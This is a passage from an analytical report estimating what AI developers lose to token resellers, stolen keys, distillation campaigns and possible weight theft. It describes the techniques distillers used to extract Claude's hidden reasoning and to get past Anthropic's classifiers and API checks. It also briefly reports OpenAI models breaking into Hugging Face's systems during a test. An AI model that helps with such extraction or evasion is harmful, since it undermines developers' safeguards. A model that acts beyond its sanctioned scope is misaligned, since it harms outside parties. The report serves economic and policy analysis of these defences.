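Someone who pays a reseller for a Claude model can't be sure of getting the one they paid for. The reseller may send the request to a cheaper Claude model, or to a free Chinese one, and label the answer with the expensive model's name. Qian reports that customers tend to notice only on difficult tasks, when the answers seem oddly poor.

If a reseller answers a request with a different company's model, the developer's model isn't used, so the developer has no serving cost and earns no revenue. Estimates of lost sales based on resellers' turnover will still include what the customer paid for that request.

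The best evidence on resold access comes from Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They identified 17 resale services and tested three popular ones in depth, with eight models on each. In their most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers reached it through Google, but only about 37% through the three resellers.

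The resellers probably didn't swap models in this case, although Qian cites it as evidence that resellers do. Zhang and colleagues also sent each service a set of test questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. At all three services, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one. The researchers suspect that the resellers saved money by limiting how much the model reasoned before answering. In that case, Google would still have served those requests, but with fewer tokens.

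Fingerprinting gives better evidence of model swapping elsewhere. Of the 24 combinations of service and model tested, 11 failed. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it. The method was right 96% of the time on models whose identity the researchers knew.

But seven of the 11 failures matched another model from the same developer, such as a newer Gemini sold as an older one, so the developer may still have received those requests. The other four matched a different company's model, and three of those were among the 18 combinations sold as OpenAI or Google models.

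Even those three are not certain. On a test of competition mathematics, the two suspicious versions of GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Perhaps the resellers sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model, or the fingerprinting was wrong.

There is no good reason to think the audit's result of three in 18 is typical, because it covered only three services in a market that may have thousands, did not test Claude, and gave a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. If it were typical, $50 million of the $300 million in the invented country would never have reached the developer. The audit does show that resellers' sales are a poor measure of how much people use the real model, even before considering whether they would have paid for it.

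### Who pays when a thief uses a customer's key

Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for it, stole AI API keys during several break-ins. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic does not say what the tokens they used cost or whether the key's owner paid for them.

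Suppose the thieves used $2,000 of tokens a day for three weeks. The customer's bill would be $42,000, and serving the requests would cost the developer about $6,300. The developer makes $35,700 from the theft if the customer pays, but loses $6,300 if it cancels the bill. Cancelling may still be worthwhile if it keeps the customer for another year, since a customer who spends $10,000 a year provides a margin of $8,500.

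A developer that thinks only about money is therefore more likely to cancel a large customer's bill than a hobbyist's. If every machine was busy at the time, cancelling the bill would cost the developer the full $42,000.

Some of the capacity resellers sell comes from other companies' products. Lenhard gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that will answer questions on any subject. Resellers can send their own customers' requests through it, and the company that runs the chatbot pays the developer for them. The developer makes its usual profit and may never learn of the misuse.

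Good figures for these losses are hard to find. Lenhard, who used to work on a service that routes requests to AI models, heard stories of companies losing millions of dollars a day to various kinds of abuse. The stories are second-hand and the companies are unnamed, so they are weak evidence for such large sums.

Fear of a large bill can also reduce legitimate sales. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about Lenhard's article of the same name, describes one programmer who is reluctant to open AI applications to the public for this reason. Willison wants developers to let customers set a spending limit at which their API key stops working.

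A developer that was always paid for the use of stolen keys would have little immediate reason to offer such a limit, since it would reduce the profit from each theft. But if many programmers are as cautious as Willison, the developer is losing sales that would not appear in any count of unauthorised use.

### What Anthropic gave up by choice

Anthropic has also turned away paying customers. In September 2025 it barred any company that is more than 50% owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff might prefer.

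An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic said it had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The second figure sounds larger, but the two may describe the same loss, since neither comes with a time period.

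Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that the ban's immediate effect "may be modest", as TRT World reported. He said Chinese groups were already choosing local models and American developers faced other barriers there. The company's own figures are better evidence of how much revenue the ban cost it, since it could see what the affected customers had been paying.

If Anthropic gave up $300 million in sales and its serving costs were 15% of revenue, it lost about $255 million in margin. The loss was much smaller if Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could sell the freed capacity to others. Some of the business presumably went to competitors, which Anthropic understood would happen, according to *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025).

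Some of the money may also have come back through resellers, who could be among the rule-breaking customers who accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate doesn't give the resellers' share. If it was a tenth, they paid Anthropic between $170 million and $230 million in those nine months, about what the executive had expected the ban to cost.

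The October 2026 share filing that contains the estimate also discusses misuse at length. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The misuse warnings Nolan quotes concern harm to other people, such as cyberattacks and phishing, rather than unpaid bills or lost customers.

### Whether the buyers would pay full price

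A busy grey market could mean that developers are turning away profitable customers. It could also just mean that people like a 90% discount.

The best evidence of profitable demand is that, before the ban, Chinese-owned companies were buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Claude at Anthropic's prices. Some customers of resellers also pay full price or more. One service in the CISPA audit charged 9% above the official rate for what it called GPT-4o mini, although the model appeared to be a cheap substitute. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people paid these prices.

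Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found increases in cryptocurrency payments from wallets with suspected links to China in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, could not confirm the cause. If buyers were responding to the releases, some of them want the newest American models and don't regard older or local ones as good enough. But this gives little indication of whether they would pay ten times as much.

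Qian gives a reason to doubt that resellers' customers would buy as much at the developer's price. Chinese AI laboratories, university groups and independent programmers are all short of money, and they now use resellers for the low prices as well as for access. A student who spends 100 yuan a month on a reseller's tokens would have to spend about 700 to buy the same amount from Anthropic.

Much depends on how buyers respond to the price, which economists measure with a number called elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the price halves the amount people buy, and a higher elasticity means a sharper fall. When the price rises from 14 cents to $1, the share of use that remains is 0.14 raised to the power of the elasticity.

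The next table applies this to the $300 million of use in the invented country, assuming that the ban ends, the cheap tokens disappear and the developer sells at list price. The serving cost is again 15 cents.

| Elasticity | Share of use that remains | Sales at list price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | $112m | $95m |
| 1 | 14% | $42m | $36m |
| 1.5 | 5% | $16m | $13m |
| 2 | 2% | $6m | $5m |

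Even in the most favourable case, the developer would get little more than a third of the amount calculated by multiplying use by list price. It could not do better by matching the resellers' price of 14 cents, which would not cover its serving cost.

Price sensitivity probably differs a lot between buyers. A company whose engineers rely on Claude every day might keep most of its use at list price, while a hobbyist might switch to a free model immediately. The most likely outcome is that most of the grey market's volume would disappear at official prices and a few companies would provide most of the revenue. Many of those companies may be ones that Anthropic cut off in 2025.

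These sums are a cost of the ban, though. The loss from resale itself depends on how many customers resellers attract in countries where the model is sold. Resellers that take only yuan through Chinese payment apps are inconvenient for most foreigners. But 40 of the 100 services that Chainalysis surveyed also accept cryptocurrency, which people can send from anywhere, so the design studio in Manchester could use them.

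Developers and resellers have data that could settle much of this. Anthropic knows how much the companies it cut off used to buy, and could look for the same patterns of work in traffic from resellers. If many of those companies appear in that traffic, the ban drove full-price customers to resellers.

Resellers' records could show how buyers respond to price. When a developer closes a large batch of accounts, cheap tokens should become scarce and prices should rise for a while. Price-comparison sites already list what resellers charge, so researchers would need the records only to see how much people bought before and after each increase.

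The developer could repeat Danaher and Smith's Megaupload comparison in countries where it does sell, by checking whether, after a reseller is shut down, new subscriptions rise most where that reseller had the most customers. Anthropic could have done this in May 2026, when it and its partners shut down a group of reseller networks. It would have had to act quickly, because one operator whose accounts it banned had access to Claude again within days.

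## Distillation and competition from copied models

Distillation can cost a developer customers even when the laboratory doing it is in a country where the developer sells nothing.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory collects ten million of Claude's answers to programming problems, trains its own model on them and lets anyone download that model for free. A software company in Ohio that spends $1 million a year on Claude then moves half of that work to the free model. Anthropic loses $500,000 a year in sales, or $425,000 in margin if running the model costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Other customers may stay with Claude but use the free model to bargain for a discount.

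Distillation reduces a developer's revenue only if the laboratory gets enough useful answers to make its model better than it would otherwise have been. The model must also be available in countries where the developer sells, and customers there must be willing to use it. It must be better value than anything else those customers could have switched to. If the Ohio company would otherwise have moved the same work to a free American model, distillation did not reduce Anthropic's revenue from that company.

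### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million more exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. In September Anthropic described campaigns by seven laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

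| Disclosed | Laboratory | Period of the campaign | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
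| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million of the 151 million must have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day.

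The other two laboratories in the September report were SenseTime, which bought conversations that resellers had recorded, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says set up its own resale service through a shell company.

All these figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using evidence such as IP addresses and details attached to the requests. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own systems.

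The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before answering. Each of Alibaba's requests included an instruction that made Claude write this reasoning where Alibaba could save it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba then used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model.

Not every exchange became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a laboratory learned.

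Without needing to train a model on Claude's answers, Moonshot passed them off as the work of its own model, Kimi. Over ten days it secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and returned the responses under Kimi's name. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. A business comparing Kimi with Claude then might have found them equally good because both answers came from Claude. If it chose Kimi because it was cheaper, Anthropic lost a customer because of answers Claude had produced.

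### Fees from distillers and losses to competitors

None of the counts measures lost revenue. If the accounts paid their bills, the exchanges were sales. The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, and the table below shows how much revenue those exchanges would have produced at three invented average prices. The last column compares each amount with Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

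| Average price per exchange | Fees for 190 million exchanges | Share of nine months' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $3.8m | 0.01% |
| 10 cents | $19m | 0.06% |
| 50 cents | $95m | 0.3% |

According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic said it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, five trillion tokens would have brought in $25 million.

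If distillers pay list price, the developer earns the same margin on their fees as on other sales, so each dollar of ordinary sales lost to the copied model cancels out a dollar of those fees. Even if distillers paid 50 cents per exchange, the developer would be worse off if distillation reduced its sales by more than 0.3%. Many of the accounts used stolen cards or keys, so the real fees, and therefore the threshold, were probably lower.

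Price cuts can cost much more than the fees bring in. If competition from copied models had made Anthropic cut all its prices by 1% over those nine months, it would have lost $332 million, more than 17 times the fees at 10 cents per exchange.

The developer's loss can also be much smaller than the rival's gain. A laboratory might save $500 million in research by learning from Claude and then sell its model only in China, where Anthropic has no sales to lose. In the June letter, Anthropic argued that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a "massive subsidy" for competitors. That figure is what American companies have spent, and they would have spent most of it whether or not anyone copied the results.

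### How much distillation contributes

In February Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In a complaint to a congressional committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

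The laboratories' behaviour suggests they find the outputs useful. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, and used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

But the outputs are cheap, so a laboratory might go to this trouble for a small improvement. At 10 cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million at list price, and probably much less through resellers. A company that spends billions on AI could easily decide that a slightly better model was worth that much.

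In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argued in July that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before setting new restrictions. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Sokhansanj suggested that DeepSeek may have been doing little more than most AI companies do. Elon Musk, for example, had testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil each other's models.

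Anthropic's September report weakens this example because it lists over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February total. These exchanges came too late to contribute to the models DeepSeek had already released, but they make it harder to argue that the company barely distils. The February total also covered only exchanges with Claude. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

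The September report provides evidence that distillers obtained full, non-public reasoning, although Sokhansanj wrote that there was none. Claude's API returned its reasoning in a coded form that customers couldn't read, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could paste the coded text into a new conversation and get Claude to write out the original.

Sokhansanj's main point still holds, because none of this shows how good the Chinese models would have been without the extra data. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the laboratories, concedes that the improvement from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. The improvement probably varies with the skill being copied and with how well the laboratory can use the data.

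Anthropic measured part of the effect by training one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software that a model has to fix, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to 许. The model trained on full reasoning failed on about 30% fewer problems.

That is strong evidence that full reasoning is more useful to a distiller than summaries. But the two scores don't show how well a laboratory would have done without distillation, when it might instead have paid programmers for worked solutions or let its model learn by trial and error. A better test would start with two identical models, train one on Claude's answers, and spend the same amount improving the other without them.

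Anthropic says its other research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, use of software tools and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes it plausible that distillation contributed a lot to the laboratories' models, at least in those skills. The laboratories' models may not have improved as much as those in the research, however, because the laboratories started with different models and may already have had good data of their own.

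Distillation could also reduce a developer's sales by helping rivals catch up sooner. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. A laboratory that learns from Claude has to wait for each new Claude model, but it may then take less time to catch up. Suppose a developer with sales of $4 billion a month has a seven-month lead, and distillation cuts it to five. If the developer loses 3% of its sales in the two months it no longer leads, it loses $240 million in revenue and $204 million in margin.

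### Why customers might stay

A rival can copy a product and still fail to win its customers. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain why with two ideas from the economist David Teece. Appropriability is how well a company can keep control of the knowledge behind its invention. Complementary assets are the other things it needs to make and sell the invention, such as factories, a sales network or a trusted brand.

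Brands and distribution can keep a company dominant even after competitors are allowed to copy its product. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the insulin market for this reason, although patents on some synthetic forms expired more than 20 years ago.

Azoulay and colleagues found that AI developers protect their knowledge more through secrecy and skills that are hard to write down than through patents. They doubted that secrecy would keep competitors out for long, but still expected a few companies to dominate because those companies would control six complementary assets: computing power for training, the means to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, ways of measuring performance, private training data, and the improvements that come from having many users.

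Distillation gives a rival only some of what it needs to compete. Claude's answers can replace some private training data, and a laboratory that runs a resale service also sees what real users ask for. Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge the quality of answers, which helped them measure their own models' performance. But copying Claude's reasoning doesn't provide the chips to serve a million customers or the staff to help a bank when something goes wrong.

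If the rival publishes its model's weights, however, it doesn't need to provide the chips or maintain a worldwide sales network. An American cloud company can run the model for its own clients, who then don't have to send their data to China. Some customers will still avoid a Chinese model for legal or political reasons.

Anthropic depends on some assets that other companies own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue, can offer competing models to the same customers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each of them or how much it pays them. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the marketplaces tie customers to Claude or mainly to the cloud companies.

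Anthropic's best protection against copied models may be Claude Code, its programming tool. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, credits it with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the business coding market. Companies have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, but expects switching costs to last.

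Some customers can switch models much more easily than others. A bank that spent six months getting Claude through its security checks won't change models to save a few thousand dollars, but a programmer who reaches several models through one routing service can switch with little effort. Many of the conversations that Xiaomi copied into Claude came through routing services common in America and Europe, so Chinese models already reach the served market this way.

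### Prices and customers in 2026

Anthropic's sales grew quickly while the largest campaigns were under way. Based on figures in its share filing, revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.9 billion in the third. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*, it earned more from AI models in July than any competitor, even though its tokens cost more.

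This is good evidence that copied models had not driven away most of Anthropic's customers by the summer. It can't rule out a smaller loss, because revenue might have grown faster without the copies. Models trained on answers collected in July had also not yet reached the market, or had only just reached it.

Sales growth slowed from about 147% in the second quarter to 46% in the third. Competition from cheap models could be one cause, but so could a shortage of computing capacity. It is also usually hard for a company to repeat a quarter in which its sales more than doubled.

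Some customers were looking at alternatives. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential and, frankly, escalating". But the article also cites data on actual purchases from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April.

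Developers can also lose revenue in ways that customer numbers don't show. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that free models can limit prices without winning much of the market. Suppose a company that pays a developer $10 million a year threatens to move its simpler work to a free model, and the developer gives it a 20% discount. The developer loses $2 million a year even though the customer hasn't switched.

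A developer might do better to let some customers leave than to cut prices for everyone. If it has $10 billion in annual sales, a 5% price cut for all customers costs it $500 million. If serving customers costs 15 cents per dollar of sales at the old prices, it would have to lose $588 million in sales, or 5.9%, to lose the same amount of margin. It will therefore prefer to offer private discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, and these don't appear in its published prices.

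Some of the free models that push prices down don't come from distillation. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American model that anyone may download. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, is reportedly developing free models too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that cheap models help Nvidia sell more chips.

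The loss from distillation is therefore the damage that copied models do beyond the damage from these competitors. If a Chinese model is only slightly better than Meta's, a customer who leaves for the Chinese one would probably have left anyway. If Claude's answers made the Chinese model much better at programming, distillation may be responsible for most of the programming work that moves to it.

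Anthropic could use its own sales data to test whether it is losing many customers to distillation. Most of the campaigns concentrated on a few skills, especially programming and the use of software tools. If the losses are large, sales for that work should fall behind Anthropic's other sales after a copied model comes out. Danaher and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for NBC. The result would be rough, because competitors who don't copy Claude are also trying hardest to improve at programming.

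If a developer loses $100 million by cutting its prices, its customers save that money. Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation can help stop a few companies from dominating AI. However, Just Security warns that widespread copying could leave developers with less reason to train the next model, because they spend billions on training and need subscriptions and API fees to recover the cost. A modest discount on current models would probably do little to discourage that spending, but a collapse in prices soon after every release could discourage it much more.

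### What it costs to stop distillation

Anthropic has made distillation harder in several ways, and each can inconvenience customers who have done nothing wrong.

Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. This makes its answers less useful for training other models, but it may also give a programmer less information for finding out why Claude misread a file.

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a blocked country, it can ask for proof of identity and ban the account if the user doesn't provide it. This is a small burden for most people. But some legitimate customers will look suspicious, such as a firm whose staff share an account over a private network, and a few may choose another developer rather than send their documents.

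A third measure, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, affects software that uses the API. After each answer, the API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Distillers had learned to make Claude print the reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. On several models, the API now rejects altered conversations from accounts created since 31 August 2026. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it rejects them from all accounts.

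Legitimate customers' software also alters conversations, for instance by replacing a long history with a short summary to save tokens. These customers can either rewrite their software or let the API discard the reasoning, but discarding it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces. If a company spends $100,000 a month on output and discarding the reasoning raises that by 20%, it pays Anthropic an extra $20,000 a month until it fixes its software. The measure can therefore raise Anthropic's revenue at first, but it also gives the customer a reason to leave.

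Customers also get some benefit. When a conversation stays the same, the API can reuse earlier work more often, which makes requests cheaper and faster. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that check each request for signs that someone is trying to extract a model's reasoning. They reportedly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Even with that low error rate, most blocked requests could be legitimate, because distillers probably send only a small share of all requests. For example, if distillers sent one million out of a billion requests and a classifier caught 90% of them, it would block 900,000. If it also blocked one in 1,000 legitimate requests, that would add another 999,000, more than half of the total blocked. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the legitimate share would fall to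 about a tenth.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate classifiers block. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, who expect most of them to fail. But when a classifier blocks an honest customer's request by mistake, that customer also has to pay and gets no answer.

Anthropic reported early results in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures the reasoning tokens they extracted. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

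A fall that large should make distillation less effective, but the benefit to rivals may fall by less than the amount of data they collect. If the number of exchanges fell in the same proportion as the data, 190 million would become between 1.9 million and 19 million. The upper figure is more than the 16 million that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic itself says that a laboratory can learn a lot from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. A laboratory can also still train on Claude's answers and summaries. The estimate can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to notice.

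Distillers can also switch to another developer's models. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but gave up because the safeguards interfered. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

This gives each developer a financial reason to do less. Suppose a laboratory could learn equally well from three developers' models. If one developer refuses to serve the laboratory, it gives up perhaps $20 million in fees but still faces the same new competitor, because the laboratory learns from the other two. Refusing protects its sales only if the others also refuse, or if the laboratory could learn something from its model that it couldn't learn from theirs. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in October, observing that defences are expensive, distillers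 are paying customers, and doing nothing is easier.

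## Stolen weights: what the thief gains and the developer loses

Defences against distillation don't stop someone from stealing the weights themselves. As of December 2025 there were no confirmed public cases of such theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. None appears to have come to light since, although Anthropic has had two other lapses, neither of which gave anyone the weights. In March 2026 it accidentally published 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Outsiders also used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected companies. They guessed its location online and had help from a member of their group who did contract work on Anthropic's models, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

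One reason for the lack of known thefts of model weights may be that distillation is easier than breaking into a data centre. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies issued a warning in September 2026 about distillation by six Chinese AI companies.

There are no thefts to study, so any displacement rate for stolen weights is a guess. The guesses below are based on the rates for music and film, adjusted for who the users would be. They leave out later competition.

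| Who uses the stolen weights | Displacement rate | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a rival that sells access in the served market | 40% to 80% | The developer |
| Customers of a rival that sells access in a blocked country | About 0% | Resellers and local AI companies |
| A foreign state | 0% | The state's targets |
| Criminals | 0% to 5% | Their victims |
| Anyone, if the thief posts the weights online | 5% to 20% | The developer and the public |

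### Selling access to a stolen model

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a thief wouldn't profit from opening a cut-price version of the developer's API, because the thief couldn't match OpenAI's prices. A country such as Russia has too few chips to serve many customers, and a small operator pays more to answer each request than a company the size of OpenAI.

Most countries are short of chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else, including Russia. The shortage would be less of an obstacle for a big Chinese technology company, which already runs its own models for many customers.

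Higher costs alone might not ruin the thief's business, because developers charge much more than they spend to serve a request. If serving tokens that Anthropic sells for $1 cost the thief 45 cents, three times Anthropic's average, the thief could charge 55 cents and still make 10 cents. Anthropic could match that price, but a developer with sales of $4 billion a month would lose $1.8 billion of that by cutting prices 45% for everyone, so ignoring a small thief would be cheaper.

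The thief's bigger problem is finding customers. Buyers in the market the developer serves can already save money legally by switching to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best of these scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. If the closed model cost a dollar and the thief charged 55 cents for a stolen copy, the open model would cost 60 cents, and few businesses would risk a lawsuit to save five cents and get a slightly better model.

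In a blocked country, the thief would compete with resellers who charge about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens. Those tokens would cost the thief 45 cents, so matching the resellers' price would mean losing about 31 cents on each sale of that size. Dave Banerjee is therefore probably right that selling access wouldn't be profitable, though the competition matters more than the thief's costs.

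Better defences against resellers could change this by making a developer's weights more tempting to steal. If Anthropic closed so many fraudulent accounts that the grey-market price rose to 60 cents, a thief could make 15 cents on the dollar in a country where nobody can buy Claude legally.

Dave Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale. Even then, he expects the developer to release the model and win on price, though he wonders in a footnote whether corporate bureaucracy would slow the developer down.

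Developers held back models in 2026 that were stronger than those they had released. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. One of the models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

If a thief starts selling a model that its developer withheld because it was too good at hacking, the developer can't simply start selling it too. Building safeguards may take months, and a government might object. The thief could have the best model on the market in the meantime, so the exception is wider than Dave Banerjee allows.

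The shortage of chips would still limit the damage. Suppose the thief can serve $20 million of requests a month for four months, and half of that money would otherwise have gone to the developer's older models. The developer loses $40 million in sales, of which $34 million is margin. If its sales are $4 billion a month, the lost sales are 0.25% of its revenue over the four months.

A thief who sells access also risks exposure. A developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. This risk would deter a government from selling access if it wanted to keep the theft secret.

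A thief could also sell the weights. Dave Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for them, but he doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. The developer would not lose a sale if that country's government would never have been its customer.

### The cost of running a stolen model

Developers can get better answers by training a stronger model or by using more computing for inference, which means running the model to answer requests. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a shift towards inference would make weights less worth stealing.

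He imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million after two years. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which at the scale of a leading developer would cost far more than the training had.

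Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 partly support his claim. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a thief operating on Anthropic's scale would spend several times the development cost on inference in six months.

But spending on training has not levelled off as it does in Ord's example. Anthropic's other computing, presumably mostly for research and training, cost nearly three times as much as serving in the same half-year. Someone who stole one model would get only part of the value of that work, since the money also paid for other models and failed experiments. Even so, the thief's saving has probably grown since 2023, whereas in Ord's scenario it would shrink.

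Extra inference makes a model much more capable, as Ord expected. The Decoder reports that in one study of hacking skills, GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of two million tokens could handle tasks that would take a human about 3.1 hours. Raising the budget to ten million tokens increased that to 10.5 hours. A thief who can't afford the extra tokens therefore gets less capability from the same weights.

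However, ten million tokens don't cost much. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on attacking a simulated company network. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, an intelligence service could make a thousand attempts for $85,000. It would have to provide its own chips, which might cost more, but the total would still be small for a government.

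The cost of inference therefore protects the developer's revenue better than it protects the public. It is a serious problem for a thief who wants to serve a million customers, but it would hardly hinder a spy who wants to read one ministry's email.

### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights stay the same while the developer releases better models and other companies publish models that anyone can download for free. Once one of these free models is as good as the stolen one, the thief has no advantage over anyone who downloads it.

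*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Raschka took the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

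A thief who had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would have had about two months before anyone could download an equally good model for free. The gap has varied, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175 days behind.

The thief's lead also depends on when the theft happens and how long it takes to get the model running. If *g* is the gap in months, *a* is the model's age when the thief takes it, and *s* is the time needed to set it up, then:

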